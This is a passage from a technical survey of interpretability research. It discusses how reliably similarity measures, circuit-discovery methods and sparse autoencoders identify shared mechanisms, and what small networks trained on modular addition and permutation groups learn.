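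In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) later showed how much CKA can miss. They deleted principal components (independent directions of variation) from the last layer of BERT, starting with those along which activations varied least. By CKA, the damaged layer remained closer to the original than the same layer in a model from another seed until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that read sentiment from the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. By Procrustes distance, the damaged layer remained closer only until about 85% of the components were gone, when accuracy was 70%.

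A third measure, a weighted form of canonical correlation, reacted sooner still, at about 55%, but it was too sensitive to the random seed. By that measure, the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Ding and colleagues concluded that researchers should test similarity measures against differences in what the representations can do. Procrustes did consistently well on several of their tests, but on one set of models no measure predicted differences in performance better than chance.

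The small ReLU networks show a related problem. The table compares ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with its rescaled copy and with the one-neuron network on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. The Procrustes values are squared distances after scaling both matrices to size 1.

| Measure | Perfect match | Rescaled copy: ReLU(x) − 0.1 × ReLU(−10x) | Different mechanism: ReLU(x + 10) − 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 1 | 1.00 | 0.87, with one neuron left over |
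| Procrustes distance, squared | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Procrustes and CKA both place the network with the different mechanism closer to the original than the rescaled copy, which is the same network up to a weight symmetry. One-to-one matching correctly places the rescaled copy closer, but it would do badly on a layer that differed by a rotation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that unequal scaling and duplicated features both shift CKA scores, so even exactly aligned networks may not score highly.

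Similarity scores also depend on the choice of inputs. If every test input were positive, the second neuron of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) would never activate. The two different mechanisms would then have a CKA of exactly 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0, and neither score would reflect what happens at x = −12.

Klabunde and colleagues recommend first deciding which transformations of the activations should not affect the score, then choosing a similarity measure that ignores them. A measure that ignores rotations makes sense for the residual stream, where coordinates have no special status. For a layer of ReLU neurons, one-to-one matching takes more of the structure into account. But even a well-chosen measure compares only what the activations contain. The rest of each network may use the same information differently, so a high score cannot establish that two models share a circuit.

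### Five ways in which circuits may correspond

Trott borrows an approach from neuroscience to compare circuits. Animals vary, but neuroscientists still generalize about cell types based on what the cells do, when they are active, which genes they express and how they connect. Trott proposes five ways in which the circuits of two models might correspond. The table gives an example claim for each, adapted from Trott's.

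| Respect | Example of a general claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Every model tested has attention heads that do X. |
| Position | The heads that do X lie halfway through the layers of every model. |
| Development | The heads that do X appear after about 2 billion tokens of training. |
| Relation to other parts | The heads that do X lie in the layer just after the heads that do Y. |
| Place in weight space | The heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space in every model. |

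Trott's best candidate for a general mechanism is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. It depends on a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one just before it. In the studies Trott cites, induction heads in different models match in function, time of appearance, relation to previous-token heads and approximate depth.

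In Trott's comparison of Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token form in layer 3 of the smallest model with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Whether these heads count as the same mechanism depends on whether the criterion includes their layer or only what they attend to.

The heads seem to match in function, although Trott cautions that an attention pattern alone does not establish what a head does. Two heads may both attend to the previous token while copying different information from it. To be sure they match, someone would have to ablate them or trace how later layers use their output.

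Whether a mechanism has the same position in two models depends on how precisely the position is specified. "In layer 3" is false for some seeds, but "in the middle layers" may hold for all of them. A difference in layer is also more substantial than a difference in place within a layer. Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change the model's output, so it doesn't matter if head 2 in one model does the job of head 7 in another. Moving a head to the next layer generally does change the output, because the head would then read a residual stream to which the previous layer has already added its output.

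How a head relates to other parts of the model can distinguish cases that otherwise look alike. Suppose the previous-token head is in layer 3 of the first model and layer 4 of the second, and the first model's induction head, in layer 4, depends on it. If the second model's induction head is in layer 5, the whole circuit has shifted by one layer and kept its internal order. If it is in layer 4, the second model can't be using the same arrangement, because heads in the same layer read the stream before either has written to it. The induction head would need an earlier source for the information, even though the second model has a previous-token head like the first model's.

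Researchers can use training checkpoints to settle whether the two heads developed at the same time. The heads' positions in weight space are the hardest to compare because of the symmetries. Rotations inside a head don't change products such as OV, so researchers can compare those instead. But separately trained models may also use different directions in the residual stream for the same feature, and researchers would have to align the streams before judging whether the heads occupy the same region.

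One objection is that two components are the same mechanism if they do the same job. Trott agrees that function is probably the only strictly necessary respect, but values the others as further ways to describe how circuits resemble each other and to strengthen the case that they match. How much the others matter also depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation. The functional claim is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a new model tracks previous tokens, but one who plans to disable particular heads or read a signal from layer 3 also needs the position to carry over.

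Whether a result supports strong universality depends on what counts as the same circuit. The definition by Chughtai and colleagues requires "the same" circuits but does not specify whether a circuit shifted by one layer qualifies. A shifted induction circuit is evidence for strong universality if only function and internal order count. If the layer also counts, it is a counterexample and supports only the weak form.

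## Whether one model has a single correct interpretation

To find out whether two models share a circuit, researchers run a discovery method on each and compare the results. If the method can return different circuits for the same model, the results may differ even if the two models work the same way. Researchers therefore need to know how much interpretations of a single model vary before they can judge whether an interpretation transfers.

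Statisticians call parameters identifiable if the data single out one set of values for them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation of a network's behavior identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers use. In the small networks they studied, explanations were almost never identifiable.

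### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to work through the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To explain the network, a researcher has to say which logic gates lead from the inputs to the output, and which neurons act as those gates.

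One strategy starts by finding a circuit, a part of the network that computes XOR on its own, and then works out which gate each of its neurons implements. The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a set of neurons, the researchers ran the network on one input, saved the neurons' values, and inserted them while the network processed another input. If those neurons implement the step, the network's output should change just as the algorithm's output does under the same swap.

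Each strategy has two places where more than one answer could pass, and more than one did in all four.

| Question | Test | Answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the task? | The part computes XOR without the rest | 85 circuits |
| What does a given circuit compute? | Each neuron's values fit a logic gate | 536 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network use? | Swaps affect the network and the algorithm alike | Both of the two algorithms tried |
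| Where in the network is the algorithm? | The same | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

The first strategy thus gave 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the researchers tested only the sparser circuits. The median number of valid locations rose from 8 to 3,700.

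Many of these explanations barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list some for another XOR network, in which one neuron receives input from two others. The first of these two computes "the network's inputs are not both 1", and the second computes "neither of the network's inputs is 1". The receiving neuron can be interpreted as computing the OR of these two values or as copying the first. These interpretations differ only when the first value is false and the second is true, which no input can produce. Two of the algorithms listed for that network also differ only in having 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate steps.

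Other differences are more substantial. In the same network, either of two neurons can serve as the gate for "at least one input is 1", and changing either one affects the output as the algorithm predicts. A researcher who reported only one of them would leave out part of how the network works.

The number of explanations fell as the researchers trained networks on more logic gates at once, up to four, so networks with more to learn may allow fewer explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

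Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an explanation that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough, even if others would work equally well. That standard is reasonable for a single network, but someone comparing two networks could choose one valid explanation for the first and a different one for the second, and then report a difference that does not exist.

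### Many circuits in one language model

A language model has far too many possible circuits to check them all, but researchers can run a discovery method repeatedly and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model should then repeat the target word.

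They used ACDC, which goes through the connections between a model's components and removes each one that has little effect on the output. In a connection, or edge, one component reads what another wrote to the residual stream. They varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture, and drew three samples of prompts for each, which gave 15 circuits per model.

Even circuits from two samples of the same band differed, though only the particular words in the prompts had changed. The standard measure of overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.795 in the smallest model and only 0.385 in the largest.

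Circuits vary more when researchers also change the method's settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, returned to GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task and tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published tools, including how to score edges, how to ablate them and how to measure success. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. Half of the pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.04 or less.

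Mahale then used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The statement gave the circuit's size and the layers where most of it lay. Pairs of circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behavior in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers.

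Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The method finds real information about where the behavior is located, but two competent analysts who use different settings can still contradict each other about it.

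The choice of discovery method can even matter more than the choice of task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The components they studied were attention heads and MLP blocks (layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers). Both methods score all the components at once instead of ablating them one by one. EAP-IG uses the model's gradients, while RelP replaces them with a relevance signal passed backward from layer to layer. Each circuit consisted of the top-scoring tenth of the components. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

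### Whether the differing circuits are interchangeable

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that their circuits are different descriptions of one mechanism. A circuit from one sample of prompts was about as accurate on another sample from the same band, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017. When they added the edges found in only one band's circuits to the edges that all the bands shared, accuracy on other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on the band the added edges came from. If those edges performed a computation specific to rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones.

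To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the first token. Direct ablation confirmed that six of these models relied on different components for the two rules. In these six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Mahale reaches the opposite conclusion for the Mary-and-John circuits. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. According to Mahale, interchangeable circuits would succeed and fail on the same examples.

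The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits chose the correct one of two names about 51% of the time, which is close to chance. There is no reason to expect circuits that hardly perform the task to agree. The largest circuits were about 95% accurate, and their raw agreement was 92%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues report raw agreement of 78% to 93% in the four larger models, where their circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%. If two circuits are each right on a share *a* of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on a² + (1 − a)² of prompts, which is 79% for an accuracy of 88% and 92% for an accuracy of 96%. The reported agreement is therefore roughly what we would expect if the circuits' errors were unrelated. The circuits are interchangeable in the weak sense that they are equally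 accurate, but neither study shows that they give the same answers.

The unrelated errors in Mahale's result are better evidence that many circuits are incomplete than that the model solves the task in many ways. GPT-2 small gets nearly every Mary-and-John sentence right, so if one circuit succeeds on a sentence and another fails, the second is probably missing something the full model uses.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the full model without using any circuit. They copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt with words in one frequency band into a prompt with words in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But this worked best in the later layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so the result reveals little about how the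 model computes it.

Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and measured the damage to that task and to the others. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing the circuit that EAP-IG found for a task damaged that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits for other tasks did. By this test, the circuits for addition and for science questions look interchangeable, probably because both contain MLP blocks that are necessary for almost everything the model does.

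Circuits made of individual neurons did much more damage to their own task (29.4 points for the same method), but they varied greatly between examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks. Whether a model seems to have one stable circuit for a task therefore depends on the size of the components that make up the circuit.

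Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits might differ within one model. The search may be unstable, several small subnetworks may reproduce the behavior equally well, or the model may contain independent pathways that can each produce the behavior. Only the last is degeneracy in the model itself. Their evidence supports the first two but doesn't establish whether the model has independent pathways. To determine that, researchers would have to ablate several circuits separately and together.

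### Keeping only the stable parts

One response is to accept only those parts of a circuit that keep reappearing. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this with a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure deletes a random selection of the examples, runs an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. The final circuit includes only the components that appear in nearly all the resulting circuits. The procedure rejects components that appear in almost none and makes no decision about the others.

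The guarantee covers small changes to the set of examples. If p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree, every decision about a component stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, after up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, removals or replacements of examples. The brackets mean rounding down. For image classifiers, the researchers usually set p to 0.6 and τ to 0.95, so r is 1. Larger sets of examples allowed guarantees for up to 59 changes. On the Mary-and-John task, the certified circuit was as accurate as the best ordinary one, at 100%, with 58% fewer edges.

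This addresses only one source of disagreement. Anani and colleagues keep the discovery method and its settings fixed, while Mahale's results vary mainly because the settings change. A method that makes the same arbitrary choice every time would also pass the test.

Requiring stability can also remove parts that matter. If two edges do the same job and each run keeps one of them at random, each appears in about half of the runs, and the procedure leaves out both. Something similar may have happened in the Pythia circuits. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it.

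### Sparse autoencoders on a fixed model

Features found with SAEs also depend on the SAEs' random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations of one model, in the same order, and varied only those weights.

Each SAE feature has two vectors, one for detecting it in the activations and one for adding it back when the SAE reconstructs them. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if both of its vectors gave the same match with a similarity of at least 0.7.

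Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words.

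These shares depend heavily on how researchers train the SAE. Larger SAEs agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. SAEs of an older type, which penalizes activity instead of allowing a fixed number of active features, also agreed more. Earlier studies of small SAEs of this type on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

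Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features reappear and whether the others matter. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar one. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to that. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The average is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study partly because the test is easier. It compares only one of each feature's two vectors, and it allows several features to match the same one.

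The stable features contributed much more than the unstable ones to the SAE's reconstruction of activations and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable ones four times as large, since unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features hardly worsened reconstruction or prediction, while removing the smaller sets of stable features worsened them much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as punctuation and parts of words.

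As a group, even the unstable features covered much the same subspace, or set of directions, in every SAE, so they were not just noise. But each SAE split that subspace into different features. For example, one SAE could describe a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets describe the whole space, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none would count as shared.

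The agreement between subspaces is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the unstable features covered about 60% of the available dimensions, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would also overlap considerably. Stronger evidence comes from a separate test, in which a classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their directions in one SAE did almost as well on another.

### The within-model baseline

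Researchers who compare circuits or features between models need to know how much these would differ within a single model. The Pythia experiments show how to measure this. The table compares the average overlap between circuits from the same condition with the average overlap between circuits from different conditions. The conditions are mainly bands of word frequency for the Pythia models, and the two rules known to use different components for the small transformers.

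| Model | Same condition, new sample | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |
| Small transformers with two rules | 0.789 | 0.211 |

The overlap of 0.366 between rare and common words in Pythia-1.4B is not strong evidence that the model handles them differently, because repeating the search on similar prompts gives an overlap of only 0.385 (first column). In the small transformers, the two rules lower the overlap much more, from 0.789 to 0.211.

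The same reasoning applies if the two conditions are models A and B. Researchers can run the discovery method several times on each model with new samples of prompts, then calculate

D = (J_AA + J_BB)/2 − J_AB,

where J_AA and J_BB are the average overlaps within each model and J_AB is the average overlap between them. Only D counts as evidence of a difference between the models. Researchers must first match the two models' components, and mistakes in matching lower J_AB. To allow for this, they can shuffle the components in a copy of model A and see how much overlap they lose when they match the copy to the original.

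The baseline should come from a single model and vary everything else that differs between the two analyses. If one team studied model A with EAP-IG and another studied model B with RelP, the baseline should measure how much the two methods disagree on one model, where Li and Subramani found an overlap of 0.23. SAE comparisons likewise need at least two SAEs per model. If two SAEs on the same model share 42% of their features, finding that SAEs on different models share 40% is little evidence that the models differ.

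High overlap also needs to be compared with a baseline. The circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so a similar overlap between two models' circuits for the same task might reflect only components that every task uses. Comparing circuits for different tasks across the two models would show how much of the overlap is specific to the task.

Even a reliable difference in structure may not matter for function. The gaps between frequency bands in the Pythia models are small though statistically significant, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found almost no difference in how well the circuits transferred. They recommend testing each circuit on every condition and running at least three searches per condition, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters. Their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, so a proper baseline can add a lot of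 GPU time to a model comparison.

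## Strong and weak universality in networks trained on algebra

Comparing small networks trained on algebra problems avoids many of these difficulties. Researchers can try every input to check whether two networks always give the same answer. They can also write down the algorithms that solve the problem and check which one a network uses. Even so, research teams have disagreed about what these networks learn and whether they all learn the same thing.

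### Adding numbers on a circle

The most studied task is modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach a limit n, as the hours do on a clock. Modulo 5, the only numbers are 0 to 4, and 3 + 4 = 2 because dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. A network receives two numbers a and b, scores every possible answer c, and outputs the one with the highest score.

In many trained networks, the scores are close to a sum of terms of the form

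2cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n),

where the whole number f is the frequency. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the top score. One way to picture this is to place each number x on a circle at an angle of 360° × fx/n, then add the angles for a and b. With n = 5 and f = 1, consecutive numbers are 72° apart. The numbers 3 and 4 are at 216° and 288°, which add up to 504°. That is the same direction as 144°, where the number 2 is. With f = 2, consecutive numbers are 144° apart, so 3 and 4 are at 72° and 216°. These add up to 288°, which is where 2 is on this circle.

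The table shows the scores for 3 + 4 modulo 5.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with f = 1 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| Score with f = 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Both added together | −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

Both frequencies give the answer 2, but the runners-up are 1 and 3 with f = 1, and 0 and 4 with f = 2. If noise made these networks choose wrongly, they would tend to make different mistakes. A network that uses both frequencies is more resistant to noise, because each frequency gives the other's runners-up low scores, which increases the correct answer's lead from 1.38 to 5.

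The task doesn't favor either frequency. Doubling every number modulo 5 turns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 into 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, and a network with f = 1 gives the doubled numbers the same scores that a network with f = 2 gives the originals. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves more generally that, when n is an odd prime, a network with one hidden layer can use any choice of nonzero frequencies and give the correct answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. It is therefore plausible that the random seed determines which frequencies a network learns.

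### A general algorithm with many versions

Chughtai and colleagues extended this algorithm from modular addition to all finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into another, subject to a few conditions. The numbers modulo n form a group under addition. Another group is S5, the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

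The algorithm relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. It has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply these to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the correct answer.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and use the sum of the diagonal entries as the score.

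If c is correct, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by an angle θ has a diagonal sum of 2cos θ, which gives the formula above.

Each group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones. Each gives its own version of the algorithm, and a network can use several and add their scores. S5 has six that distinguish at least some of its elements from others. The simplest, the sign representation, assigns 1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, so it only narrows the answer to half of the 120 elements. The others use matrices with four to six rows.

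Chughtai and colleagues first studied one S5 network closely. It used the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation. When they kept only the part of the scores that these two predict, the test loss (error on new inputs) fell by 70%. When they removed the standard representation of the answer from the hidden neurons, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

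They then trained 56 networks, one for each combination of seven groups, two architectures and four seeds. The architectures were a small transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of neurons without attention. They concluded that all 56 networks use the three-step algorithm but that the representations vary with the seed. Across 50 seeds on S5, most networks learned the sign and standard representations, some learned others, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The number of representations also varied, and transformers consistently learned fewer than MLPs despite having more parameters.

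Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality (shared principles, different features and circuits) and against the strong form. The S5 results are better evidence against strong universality than the choice of frequency in modular addition. When n is prime, relabeling the numbers turns any frequency into any other, so two networks with different frequencies differ only by a relabeling that leaves the task unchanged. No relabeling of S5 turns the one-dimensional sign representation into a four-dimensional one, yet networks with the same training data and architecture differ in which representations they learn.

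### A rival account of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same MLP architecture and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the reorderings of six objects. In their account, the neurons test whether the answer belongs to certain sets of elements, called cosets, and the networks don't multiply matrices.

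For example, one coset of S5 contains the 24 reorderings that move the object in place 1 to place 5. Suppose a neuron has to test whether two reorderings, done one after the other, have this effect. The first moves the object in place 1 to some place j, and the second moves the object in some place k to place 5, so together they have the effect exactly when j = k. The neuron can test this by adding two numbers and checking whether the total is zero. The first reordering contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on j, and the second contributes the negative of the number assigned to k.

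A ReLU neuron passes on only positive totals, so it misses half of the mismatches. A second neuron with the opposite signs detects the rest. Neurons that test all 25 combinations of starting and final place can identify any of the 120 reorderings.

Stander and colleagues found that the values of more than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most neurons the variation within cosets was close to zero. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. They also altered the networks to test predictions of the coset account. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons had no effect on accuracy, but reversing only one reduced it to 0%, because the inputs no longer canceled.

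In another test, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, and the average loss fell from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹³. They argued that Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm does not predict this. However, ReLU(s) equals s/2 + |s|/2, and the s/2 part is just a sum of one term from each input, so it carries no information about how the inputs combine. Removing it could help any network that relies on the |s| part, whether or not it uses cosets. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular addition also keep working perfectly when a broad class of other functions replaces ReLU. The test is therefore weak evidence that the networks use cosets specifically.

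Each team claimed that its account covered the networks in general, so the two accounts can't be reconciled by saying that different seeds led to different algorithms.

### How the two accounts fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more networks on S5 and found that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and is nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported. Neither earlier team had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

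The connection is easiest to see for the 24 reorderings of four objects. If we label the corners of a regular tetrahedron 1 to 4, each reordering matches a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners the same way. The matrices of these rotations and reflections form a representation. Suppose a neuron's input is the height of the corner where corner 1 ends up. This height comes from the reordering's matrix, and it is the same for every reordering that sends corner 1 to the same place. Those reorderings form a coset. S5 works the same way with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. We can read the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example above as the heights of these points.

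In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, each neuron compares two such heights, one set by each input, and there is at least one neuron for every pair of points. This also explains a result that Chughtai and colleagues had left open. S5 has two four-dimensional representations, but their networks learned the standard one much more often. The standard representation needs 5 points, and therefore at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and at least 100 neurons. Their MLPs had only 128 hidden neurons. Across all the representations, networks more often learn those that need fewer points. The seed still determines what an individual network learns, but some outcomes are predictably more common.

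Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test than ablation. They turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the correct answer's lead in the idealized network is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right. A poor explanation allows large differences, so the accuracy it guarantees is low.

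Their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and calculating the guarantee took about a third as long as trying every input. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the calculation may have been too pessimistic. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network that the coset account could not describe and got qualitatively similar results, so passing those tests is weak support for the coset account.

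The new explanation also guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 did not fit it. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and others did not measure all the heights in the same direction. The networks with inconsistent directions also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. All 100 were still almost perfectly accurate. So a complete explanation of one network can fail for another, even when they share a task and an architecture and every neuron in both has the same basic properties.

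### Clocks and pizzas

A separate dispute concerns modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that transformers trained to add numbers modulo 59 learn at least two different algorithms. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, as described above. This requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two points on the circle, then works out the answer from the direction of the average. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

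The table shows three pairs of numbers that add up to 2 modulo 5, all with f = 1.

| Pair | Direction of the average | Distance from the center | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 72° | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 + 4 | 252° | 0.81 | 2 | 1.62 |
| 0 + 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 2 | 0.62 |

The averages all lie on one line through the center, at 72° or directly opposite at 252°. Each answer has its own line, and the region around it looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. When the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the center, where the slices are hard to tell apart. The Pizza score therefore depends on the difference between a and b, as well as their sum:

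|cos(πf(a − b)/n)| × 2cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n).

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. Their measure of "distance irrelevance" is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends only on a − b, and near 1 if a − b makes no difference. A transformer with ordinary attention scored 0.85, and one with attention fixed to treat both inputs equally scored 0.17. They also measured whether small changes to the two inputs' embeddings (the vectors that represent them) affect the scores in the same way, as they should under the Pizza algorithm. The similarity was 99% for the transformer with fixed attention and 33% for the one with ordinary attention.

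They then trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As attention became more flexible, the learned algorithm changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and in wider networks this change came at a more flexible level of attention. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once. If this is right, changing one training setting can produce a different algorithm with the same perfect accuracy.

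Most of the networks did not clearly fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles by the study's strict standard, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work, so their comparison covers only part of what the transformers learned.

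### A shared template

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions that MLPs learn are all versions of one algorithm. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In nearly all first-layer neurons, the input was close to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with exact waves of this kind usually left the networks' accuracy unchanged, although later layers in transformers needed a more complicated formula.

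McCracken and colleagues compare the shared algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one large modular problem into smaller ones. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and combining several frequencies leaves one. These groups are approximate, so the method works even when n is prime and has no smaller factors to use.

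This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that if the frequencies are random, a number proportional to log n is enough to give the correct answer a clear lead. The trained networks followed this pattern as n increased, except for MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use every possible frequency (29 when n is 59). Adding a layer or learned embeddings reduces this to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

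The prediction about frequencies is informative because a network could solve the task and violate it, as the single-layer MLPs do. The claim that neurons respond to approximate groups is less informative. A neuron that follows a wave is active wherever the wave is above zero. Once the numbers are in the right order, this is always a run of neighbors, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any such wave satisfies their theorem. A square wave is also active on a run of neighbors, so the claim covers networks built from square waves as well as those built from cosines. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from square waves reach perfect accuracy as they get wider, just as those built from cosines do.

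### Discs and a torus

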